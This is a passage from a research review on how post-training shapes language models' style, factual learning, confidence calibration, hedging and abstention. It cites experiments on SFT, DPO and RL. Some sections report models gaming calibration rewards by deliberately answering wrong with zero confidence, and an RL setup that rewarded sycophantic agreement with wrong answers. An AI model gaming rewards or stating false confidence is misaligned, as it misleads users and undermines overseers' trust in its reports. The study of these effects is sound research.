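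The averages revealed the subject of the training data. When Minder and colleagues used a standard tool to translate these average vectors into words, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data at the most revealing position. Adding the vector back while the model wrote produced text that resembled the training data in both format and content. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on baking text responded with a heading for a cake recipe.

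Minder and colleagues also gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of each model's training. With five queries to the models, it identified the broad purpose in 91 percent of cases. An agent with 50 queries but no information about activations did so in 39 percent.

To find out why models learn such a vector, Minder and colleagues removed its effect from three models trained on false facts. All three then did worse on their own training data. On ordinary text, two did better and the third did slightly worse, by about as much as it did after control changes. A constant push toward the training topic therefore lowers the training loss, but it can make the model worse on other text.

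Adding 4,000 ordinary, unrelated web documents to 40,000 training documents substantially weakened the trace. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the level of the controls, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was smaller in the other two models tested. Zhang and Wu had found that mixing Wikipedia text into PubMed reduced the shift in style and topic only modestly. However, the two studies used different measures, and Wikipedia's formal prose may do little to offset academic style.

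The strong traces seem specific to narrow datasets. Minder and colleagues found no clear trace when they compared three base models with their chat versions, and almost none in models fine-tuned on broader collections of questions about food, biomedical or satellite images. A large post-training set such as Olmo 3's, with its 22 sources, has no single topic that could produce a constant push.

Broad post-training may still leave a shared style, since deployed chat models have recognizable word habits. The test used web text, which contains no user requests, so it could have missed a style that appears only when a chat model is answering someone. Minder and colleagues also had to guess at the chat models' training data, using a public dataset as a stand-in.

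### Quantity and format

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, challenge the idea that style and facts are different kinds of thing to learn. Their first two experiments, on Gemini 1.5 Pro, seem to support that idea. In the first, they fine-tuned models to answer in one of ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic or melancholic, using about 500 to 700 short conversations for each. Another model matched the answers to the correct tones 96 percent of the time. In the second, they fine-tuned models on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather in 2024, after Gemini's training data ended. These models answered only 11 percent of questions about the articles correctly.

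But the experiments differed in more than whether they taught style or facts. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone amounts to about 5 bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone models were also trained and tested on conversations, whereas the Wikipedia models were trained on articles and tested on questions.

Zhao and colleagues varied these factors separately across nearly 700 fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 models and ran six tests on each. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training data rose in proportion. Training on questions and answers usually worked best. It beat training on Wikipedia-style articles even when the test was to fill in a blank in such an article. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts. Facts about a persona that the model was supposed to adopt, such as a park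 ranger, were not significantly easier to learn than facts about real people, animals or companies.

Later work helps explain why format matters. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a small model invented capital cities using only statements such as "The capital of X is Y". It completed those statements correctly 99.5 percent of the time, but never correctly completed the list entry "- Capital of X:". A second copy had first been trained on other capitals in five formats, none of them list entries. After the same training on the invented capitals, it completed the list entries correctly 97.7 percent of the time. When the earlier training paired countries with the wrong capitals, accuracy was still 64 percent.

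The second copy had therefore learned a general way of retrieving facts, which is itself shared across examples. Adding a single vector to the first copy's activations raised its accuracy on list entries from zero to 92 percent. Gemini may likewise have learned more from the Wikipedia articles than its 11 percent score suggests. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on repeated statements of a fact often gave approximately correct answers that failed a strict test, and that training on varied examples greatly reduced this problem.

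Zhang and Wu's findings and those of Zhao and colleagues conflict less than their interpretations do. Zhang and Wu call style a simple feature and factual knowledge a complex one, but they compared one shared style with the facts of an entire field, written as articles. They did not separate the difficulty of a fact from the number of facts or their format. Zhao and colleagues did separate them, using about 10,000 characters of training data for each fact. With that much repetition, many examples teach the same fact, much as they would teach a tone.

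The result about personas also has limits. The persona facts were new information, such as how many miles of trail the ranger knew, whereas a base model can already write formally. So the result shows that a model learns facts about its own role no more easily than facts about the world, but not that a new fact is as easy to learn as a familiar style.

Both accounts predict that a model will learn style first from ordinary post-training data, where thousands of answers share a tone but each contains different facts. A dataset that repeats one new fact as often as its style would better test the disagreement. Minder and colleagues' false-fact documents come fairly close, since each set covers one topic and only 5 to 15 key facts. For many of their models, the agent could identify the general subject but few of the details. That slightly favours Zhang and Wu's view, but a model may have learned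 details that the agent couldn't detect from outside.

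## Answer confidence and calibration

When the answers in the training data share a confident tone, a model can copy it like any other style. Post-training also raises the probabilities that a model assigns to its own answers, including wrong ones. The training examples explain part of this increase, but much of the rest seems to come from training objectives that reward certainty even when the data don't support it.

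### Two kinds of confidence

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80 percent and "Sydney" 20 percent. If the user then asks how sure it is, the model might write "I'm 95 percent sure". The 80 percent comes from the calculation that produced the answer, while the 95 percent is text that training shapes like any other text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that either number can be well calibrated when the other is not, and that users see only the text.

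The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Here is an example with 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 |
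| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.20 |

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09

ECE can be misleading on its own. This model gets 67 answers right, so if it reported 67 percent confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help find the errors. ECE can also fall when an overconfident model becomes more accurate without becoming less confident. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

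Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports they reviewed on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence about causes comes from small open models.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues studied how well calibrated models are about the meanings of their answers rather than about individual tokens. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.

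Nakkiran and colleagues think base models are well calibrated because poor calibration would leave an easy way to reduce the loss. For example, if a model is 70 percent confident on questions it gets right 60 percent of the time, lowering its confidence to 60 percent would cut the average loss by about 0.023 per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy to learn, but they have only partial theoretical support for this.

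How easy the adjustment is depends on how well the model can predict its own answers. It writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely on the right questions, it has to estimate before it starts writing how likely it is to give such an answer. This estimate requires only the distribution of the model's own answers, not the correct answer. The model can plausibly make it for a question about a capital city, but doing so is much harder for a mathematics problem whose answer emerges after a page of working.

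This led Nakkiran and colleagues to predict that base models would be calibrated when they answered directly, and that step-by-step reasoning could break this calibration. They also predicted that RL and DPO could break it, because the argument depends on cross-entropy loss over responses, which neither method uses. They ran more than 650 evaluations on two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions, with models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters.

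Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small ones did about as well as large ones. The same models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems. Their most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

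Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition itself by training small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. The models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. This supports the theory more strongly than the overconfidence of post-trained models does, because the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RL but doesn't rule it out.

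### Confidence after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95 percent. Post-training multiplied the number of these errors by 10 to 35.

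Part of the increase arises because post-trained models are confident more often, including when they are right. Dividing the confident errors by all confident answers allows for this:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
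| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Answers with at least 95 percent confidence should be wrong no more than 5 percent of the time. All five base models met that standard, and none of the post-trained models came close.

Asking a model the same question again doesn't reliably expose its confident errors. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a post-trained model had confidently answered wrong, and 68 percent of the errors came back unchanged.

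The chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, accounts for some of the increase in confident errors. When Huang and colleagues tested three post-trained models without it, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the prompt listed for the base models includes two worked examples and the one for the post-trained models has none. The figures also vary within the paper, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size. For Qwen3 8B, the increase with the chat format is 35-fold in the main comparison and 10-fold in this one. Post-trained models are less accurate than base models in the main results but more accurate in a breakdown by dataset.

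In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) also found that post-training worsens calibration, using a different test. They measured the probabilities that six pairs of base and post-trained models gave to the four options in MMLU questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the chat format and 0.220 with it, so most of the increase came from post-training rather than the chat format. The increase without the chat format varied widely between models; it was 0.02 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.32 in Gemma 3 4B.

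They also asked the models to state, as a percentage, how likely each option was to be correct. Average ECE was about 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models with the chat format. Base models can therefore have well-calibrated answer probabilities but state poorly calibrated percentages. Post-training also made the stated percentages less calibrated.

The chat format also affects stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer to post-trained models in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and the models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Moving a model's answer to the user's turn before asking about confidence therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

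### SFT, DPO and RL compared

Post-trained models have usually gone through several stages, so comparing them with base models can't show which stage raised their confidence. Tülu 3 8B has a public checkpoint for every stage, and Huang and colleagues tested each one on their full set of questions:

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% |
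| After SFT | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After RL on checkable answers | 852 | 13% |

SFT quadrupled the number of confident errors, and DPO added more of them than any other stage. But each stage started from the model the previous stage produced, so these results don't show what DPO or RL would have done if applied directly to the base model.

After SFT, the first-token entropy of Zephyr, a descendant of Mistral 7B, fell by 37 percent, which means its options were less spread out. Its confident errors nevertheless fell from 186 to 13, then rose to 655 after DPO. Huang and colleagues explain that the SFT model answered in full sentences, and normal variation in words such as "the" pulled the average probability below 95 percent.

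Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this problem by counting meanings. They tested another SFT and DPO sequence built on the same Mistral model and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. The two studies agree about DPO but not about SFT.

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the argument for calibration should apply to it too, but only for questions like those in the training data. Seeing only one answer per prompt makes the model nearly certain of its answers. If that certainty carries over to trivia the model knows less well, the model becomes overconfident. This could explain why SFT increased confident errors in Tülu 3, though neither study tested the explanation.

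Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with SFT, RL and DPO, using identical data and 1,600 steps each time, and averaged the results over seven tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| RL | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
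| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The starting model had already been through RL, so the experiment mainly tests which method can correct overconfidence. ECE fell in all three cases, but accuracy also rose, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy even if its confidence stays the same. Judging by AUROC, only SFT clearly improved the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The training data included questions asking the model whether its own answer was correct. Learning how often "Yes" is the right response to these questions teaches the model calibration directly, so the SFT result depends on the data as well as the method.

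The improvement helped in deciding when a model should look up documents. Xie and colleagues had the models do so whenever their confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's look-up rate only from 25 to 31 percent, because its confidence was nearly always close to zero or one. The same change increased the SFT model's rate from 2 to 84 percent, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often that model looks things up.

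Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, followed Qwen3-8B through RL on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The model's average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five tests, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as accuracy rose from 49 to 60 percent. The drop in ECE alone would suggest that calibration improved, but a measure restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy worsened, rising from 0.312 to 0.362.

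*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also reports that SFT leaves models much better calibrated than RL, even on unfamiliar kinds of data. It argues that RL can only reinforce responses the model already produces, nearly all of which already give the final decision a very high probability. However, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* that RL gave the most reliable confidence for combining several sampled answers, while SFT gave the best signal for when to stop reasoning early.

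Even rewards that favour false certainty may have little measurable effect in a short training run. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used RL to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for words that express certainty. On 1,000 MMLU questions, expected calibration error was 0.103 after this training, compared with 0.097 before it and 0.099 after ordinary SFT. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41), so the experiment doesn't show the collapse named in the paper's title, though it doesn't rule out a small effect. The training rewarded what the model wrote, while the test measured the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, so the test could have missed a change in stated confidence.

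### What comes from the data

The clearest evidence that models learn stated confidence from examples comes from changing the examples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that SFT on examples with well-calibrated confidence statements cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.34 to 0.14 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.47 to 0.25 on others. RL that rewarded only correct answers left the model miscalibrated.

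On the less familiar questions, however, AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's overall confidence had become more realistic, but its confidence in individual answers had become slightly worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. This resembles the earlier example of a model that learns how often to abstain but not which questions to abstain on.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) proposes a more direct way to study this. It compares how strongly a model's stated confidence is influenced by training examples related to the question and answer, and by examples related only to the confidence wording. If the wording examples have more influence, the model may be copying how people express confidence rather than judging its answer.

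Preference data can teach overconfidence through the reward model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added random confidence scores to existing responses. When two responses differed only in that score, the reward models tested consistently rated the high-confidence one higher, even if the response was bad. Preference datasets at the time rarely contained explicit confidence scores, so the models had probably generalized from something else, such as an assertive tone in the chosen responses.

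Leng and colleagues reduced the bias by changing the data, fine-tuning reward models to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. Training Llama 3 8B with such a reward model reduced ECE on grade-school mathematics by 6.4 points compared with standard RL and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. This is good evidence that preference data can control stated confidence, at least in the models of that time.

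Maximizing reward can make a model overconfident even when the reward is accurate and no training example expresses certainty. Suppose a model has narrowed a question to two answers, and in such cases the one it rates more likely is right 60 percent of the time. SFT on the correct answers would teach it to give that answer a probability of 60 percent. RL that rewards only right answers favours giving that answer every time, as in the earlier example of guessing B. This raises the model's accuracy from 52 to 60 percent but leaves it 100 percent confident.

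Without a term that encourages variety, a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns as much reward as one that puts it all on a single correct response. Ma and colleagues' claim that any best policy puts all its probability on one response is therefore too strong. But a best policy can't spread its probability over different final answers if only one is right, so the pressure toward certainty about the answer remains.

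DPO has a similar tendency. For each pair, it trains the model to increase a margin, m, which measures how far training has shifted the odds toward the chosen response. The loss is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), so the push toward a larger margin has strength σ(−m). This is 0.5 when m is zero and 0.047 when m is 3, and it keeps shrinking as m grows but never reaches zero. Huang and colleagues argue that when a pair concerns a fact the model lacks, training can still increase the margin by making the model more certain, without adding any knowledge.

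The best margin still depends on the data. If the same pair appeared many times and the chosen response won 60 percent of the comparisons, the best margin would be ln 1.5, or about 0.4, as in the earlier calculation for reward models. Preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, so they contain no disagreement that would limit the margin.

Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO for repeated passes over the same data. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6 to 43.8 percent. The data did not change, so the extra passes must have caused the increase. The effect also depends on the model, since Qwen3 8B's margins did not grow comparably.

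The evidence that models learn confidence from their data is therefore stronger for stated confidence, which changes when the examples or the reward model's labels are changed. Answer probabilities appear to depend more on the objective and the amount of training. No study here separates the effect of the data from the effect of the training method within a single full post-training run, so how much each contributes is unknown.

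### Training for calibration

Developers can correct some overconfidence after training. Sahoo used 200 questions to fit a simple adjustment to the probabilities of the four answer letters, and this cut expected calibration error (ECE) on other questions by 40 to 64 percent. Confident errors on open factual questions are harder to remove. Huang and colleagues tried five methods that need no retraining, including cautious prompts and repeated sampling, and none eliminated more than 8.3 percent of these errors.

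Another approach is to have the model state its confidence during RL and reward it for accuracy on both counts. If c is the stated confidence, one such scheme pays 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c²

The derivative with respect to c is 2(p − c), so the best confidence to state is c = p. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also gets more reward by answering as accurately as it can.

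Small changes can make such a reward easy to game. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, examined versions that drop the payment for being right or double the penalty for inaccurate confidence. The table shows the average reward when the model states its confidence honestly:

| Chance of being right | Confidence penalty only | Payment for being right, normal penalty | Payment for being right, double penalty |
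|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With only a confidence penalty, a model loses nothing by deliberately answering wrong and stating zero confidence. Doubling the penalty makes this strategy worthwhile whenever the model has less than a 50 percent chance of being right.

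Tan and colleagues found both problems in practice. When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B with only the confidence penalty, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. They also tested the double penalty on questions about a set of documents after removing some of them. Accuracy on the hardest questions was 9.6 percent with the double penalty, compared with 20.3 percent with the normal penalty and 21.0 percent for a model rewarded only for right answers. Some models learned to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence. On one mathematics dataset, the double penalty hardly affected accuracy, so models don't always exploit a reward that can be gamed.

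Even a reward that can't be gamed in this way may interfere with learning. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, because improving accuracy tends to increase confidence while improving calibration requires reducing it. On a competition mathematics test, they found that accuracy was 40.0 percent with ordinary RL and 32.8 percent with the scheme with the normal penalty. Over five tests, however, the difference was less than one point when both models had to state their confidence. Tan and colleagues also found little loss of accuracy from this scheme on most datasets.

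Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by rewarding correctness and calibration separately. The model first writes its reasoning and answer, and only these tokens receive the correctness reward. It then states its confidence, and only those tokens receive the calibration reward. The target for the stated confidence combines whether that answer is correct with the share of correct answers among several responses to the same question. In Qwen3-8B, this method reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as ordinary RL.

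Tan and colleagues object that this reward doesn't always favour honesty. It penalizes the absolute difference between stated confidence and its target. If the target were only whether the answer was right, a model with a 70 percent chance of being right would earn the most reward on average by stating 100 percent. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, though, a version that used only individual outcomes as targets had an ECE of 0.138, so the flaw had little visible effect there.

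For DPO, Huang and colleagues capped the margin and set the cap lower for prompts where the starting model is uncertain. Once a pair reaches its cap, it no longer pushes the model toward greater certainty. After eight passes through the data, this method produced 1,559 confident errors, 35 percent fewer than standard DPO, and kept accuracy at 47.6 percent.

After one pass, however, the reduction was only 2.4 percent. Standard DPO produced 1,630 confident errors after one pass, close to the 1,559 produced by eight passes with the limit, so a developer could get most of the benefit by stopping early. Calibration also still worsened with the limit, as ECE rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.332 after eight. The limit mainly prevents long DPO runs from adding confident errors and does little to remove those caused by earlier training.

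## Hedging and saying "I don't know"

Most answers from a language model don't include a probability, so users have to judge the model's confidence from its wording. Hedging is wording that marks an answer as uncertain, as in "It's probably Canberra". Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence, as in "I don't know". Refusal means declining a request as harmful or not permitted. A bare "I can't help with that" could be an abstention or a refusal, so a count of declined requests may include both. The earlier example of "I don't know" labels showed that a model can learn how often to abstain without learning when to do so, and the same is true of hedging.

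### The right number of hedges in the wrong places

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong and hedges 20 of its answers. The hedging rate matches the error rate, but the hedges may not be on the errors:

| Answers | Hedges only on wrong answers | Hedges placed at random, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged and wrong | 20 | 4 |
| Hedged and right | 0 | 16 |
| Plain and wrong | 0 | 16 |
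| Plain and right | 80 | 64 |

A user who checks every hedged answer catches all 20 errors if the hedges are placed perfectly, but only four if the same number of hedges are placed at random. With random placement, hedged and plain answers are both right 80 percent of the time, so a hedge carries no information about whether an answer is right.

People treat plain answers as confident ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 participants hard trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer. They relied on the AI nearly 90 percent of the time when the opening was plain or emphatically certain, but chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time when it was hedged.

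Yule's Y is a measure of placement. If a is the number of hedged wrong answers, b hedged right answers, c plain wrong answers and d plain right answers, then

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

Perfect placement gives 1, random placement gives (16 − 16)/(16 + 16), or zero, and putting all 20 hedges on right answers gives −1. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare hedged answers with emphatically certain ones. They asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions in different scenarios, such as an employee trying to impress a boss. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a model's score could change drastically between scenarios even though the questions were identical. A single empty category is enough to produce a score of 1 or −1, so some of the extremes may come from models that rarely used one kind of wording.

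A model that hedges too rarely can leave most of its errors unmarked, even if it hedges only when it is wrong. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which ChatGPT gave wrong answers about the sources of news excerpts 67 percent of the time. It hedged only 7.5 percent of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge had been on a wrong answer, about eight in nine errors would have come without a warning.

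### What examples and raters teach about uncertainty

A model may learn how often to hedge partly from the example responses in its SFT data. Ulmer and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from each of four public datasets for words that express certainty or uncertainty. Expressions of certainty outnumbered expressions of uncertainty in all of the datasets but Tülu 3. However, most of the expressions were ambiguous in every dataset except Aya. The expressions that were most common in a range of text collections also tended to be common in models' answers. This is only weak evidence of copying, because Ulmer and colleagues could not confirm that the models had trained on those texts.

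Zhou and colleagues traced overconfident wording to training on human preferences. In the GPT-3 family, the base and SFT models used more uncertain than certain wording, while the model trained on human feedback did the opposite. They then examined four preference datasets used to train a public reward model and found uncertain wording in 4.47 percent of chosen texts and 5.02 percent of rejected ones. Certain wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the labels were biased against uncertainty but not towards emphatic certainty.

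The reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain openings, 0.82 to openings that expressed certainty and −1.86 to openings that expressed uncertainty. But Zhou and colleagues scored phrases such as "I think it's" with no answer attached, so these figures may not apply to complete answers.

Movva found a larger penalty in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that Zhou and colleagues had also studied. With length held constant, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower than direct ones. If such responses win about 43 percent of these comparisons, the earlier formula for preference training implies that, with β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the best policy would give the uncertain response less than 6 percent of the time. This category includes deflection, so the penalty for hedging alone could be smaller. In other datasets, Reddit users favoured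 definitive answers by 8 points, while annotators in PRISM, a dataset about values and controversial topics, disfavoured definitive opinions by the same amount.

This may be partly because people notice fewer factual errors in assertive text, a finding Lamparth and colleagues cite from earlier research.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including some of the best available, on complete answers phrased as either "The answer is..." or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a plain one, though it can reasonably prefer a plain right answer to a hedged one. All five significantly preferred the plain wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percent.

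Fein and colleagues then removed the part of the reward models' activations most closely associated with hedging. Afterwards, the models preferred plain answers on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers on those they had judged incorrectly. They therefore had some information about where hedges belonged, but a general penalty on uncertain wording had outweighed it.

Preference data can also teach a model to hedge more. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of responses about images, with ratings from GPT-4V. In pairs whose responses were similar in length, the chosen responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on pairs with these ratings, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges as before across three tests. The share of responses with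 at least one hedge rose from 79 to 98 percent on one test and from 11 to 55 percent on another.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model that hedges every response gives users no useful signal. Hedges on particular details in a long image description could still be informative, but Liang and colleagues counted hedges without checking whether the hedged details were the incorrect ones.

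A reward model can learn to favour hedged responses as a side effect of training for something else. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a control dataset, used in an experiment on harmful preferences, whose chosen responses were longer and more hedged than the rejected ones. After the reward model was trained on this dataset, the correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

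Developers can penalize a model for each hedge, but this doesn't teach it which claims to hedge. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) multiplies the reward for an image caption by about 0.905 for every hedge beyond an allowed number, so five extra hedges cut the reward by 39 percent. The penalty is the same whether the hedged detail is right or wrong. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead has an AI judge rate whether a response's confidence matches its correctness. This rewards hedging in the right places, but only if the judge can tell which answers are correct.

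### Training a model to abstain

In the SFT approach described earlier, developers test the base model and relabel the questions it usually gets wrong with "I don't know". The accuracy cut-off they choose determines how many abstentions the training set contains. Under Kang and colleagues' cut-off, a question that the model answered correctly five times out of 12 became an example of abstention. Requiring higher accuracy would prevent more wrong answers but also lose more right ones.

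RL can teach abstention without such labels. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right has an average reward of p, so the model should answer only when p is greater than t. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards for abstaining could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

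A model can give fewer wrong answers without abstaining selectively. If it abstains on a random fifth of questions, it gives a fifth fewer wrong answers, but also a fifth fewer right ones. Selective abstention reduces wrong answers by a larger proportion than right ones. The results with moderate rewards fit this pattern. Kang and colleagues' comparison with randomly placed labels is more direct evidence that training can produce selective abstention.

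### Questions that an image cannot answer

Training can make vision-language models, which take images as well as text, abstain much more often, but it is hard to tell whether they have learned when to abstain. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models on 900 questions about 176 images. None of the questions could be answered from the images, and some were vague, subjective or based on a false premise.

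Suresh and colleagues compared the original models with versions that had gone through post-training on a separate set of 10,000 examples. Besides SFT and DPO, they tested ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term, and SimPO, a preference method that doesn't compare the model with its starting version. The table shows the share of questions each model declined when the prompt contained no instruction about declining. The figures in brackets are the shares of responses that mixed declining with an attempt to answer:

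| Training | InternVL3 2B | InternVL3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 14% (2%) | 27% (2%) | 35% (2%) |
| SFT | 88% (28%) | 90% (17%) | 95% (18%) |
| ORPO | 84% (33%) | 87% (13%) | 94% (22%) |
| DPO | 40% (2%) | 31% (1%) | 89% (24%) |
| SimPO | 20% (3%) | 28% (2%) | 39% (3%) |

SFT and ORPO made all three models decline most of the questions, while the effect of DPO depended heavily on the model. Some responses mixed a refusal with an answer. For example, a response might state that the image doesn't show a man's occupation and then name one. These mixed responses show that a model can learn the wording of a refusal to answer without withholding the answer. Excluding them did not change the main results.

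The models' stated reasons are also ambiguous evidence. Before SFT, InternVL3 2B declined 125 questions and cited a lack of visual evidence for 77 of them. After SFT, it declined 789 and gave that reason every time. This could mean that the model learned to recognize missing evidence, or only that it learned a stock explanation.

To check for needless abstention, Suresh and colleagues gave every version of each model a harmless request, "Explain what is in the image", for each of the 176 images. None of the models declined. The result is reassuring, but the test is not demanding because the request looks very different from the questions in the main test. A model that declined every specific question about an image could still pass.

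Scores on MMMU, an exam with images, provide some further evidence that training did not teach models to decline questions indiscriminately. A model that declined most exam questions would lose many points, but after training, score changes ranged from a loss of 2.15 points to a gain of 0.92, and none was statistically significant. A stronger test would use answerable and unanswerable questions about the same images, written in the same style.

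### Grading as a rival explanation

The way developers grade answers may explain low abstention better than the wording of the training data does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that when a test gives credit only for right answers, "I don't know" never scores better than a guess. In the scheme above, t is zero for such a test.

This explanation is strong for RL on checkable answers, because the grade is the reward. Kang and colleagues changed only the reward for abstaining, and their models switched between guessing and abstaining on unfamiliar questions. SFT has no grades, but the relabelling experiments and the vision-language study show that example responses can greatly change how often a model abstains. Developers' wish for high test scores may still influence which examples they choose.

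Grading for correctness is a weaker explanation for a lack of hedging. If a grader checks only the answer, "probably Canberra" gets the same score as "Canberra", so the grading doesn't train the model to drop the hedge. Raters and reward models that penalize uncertain wording are a more likely cause.

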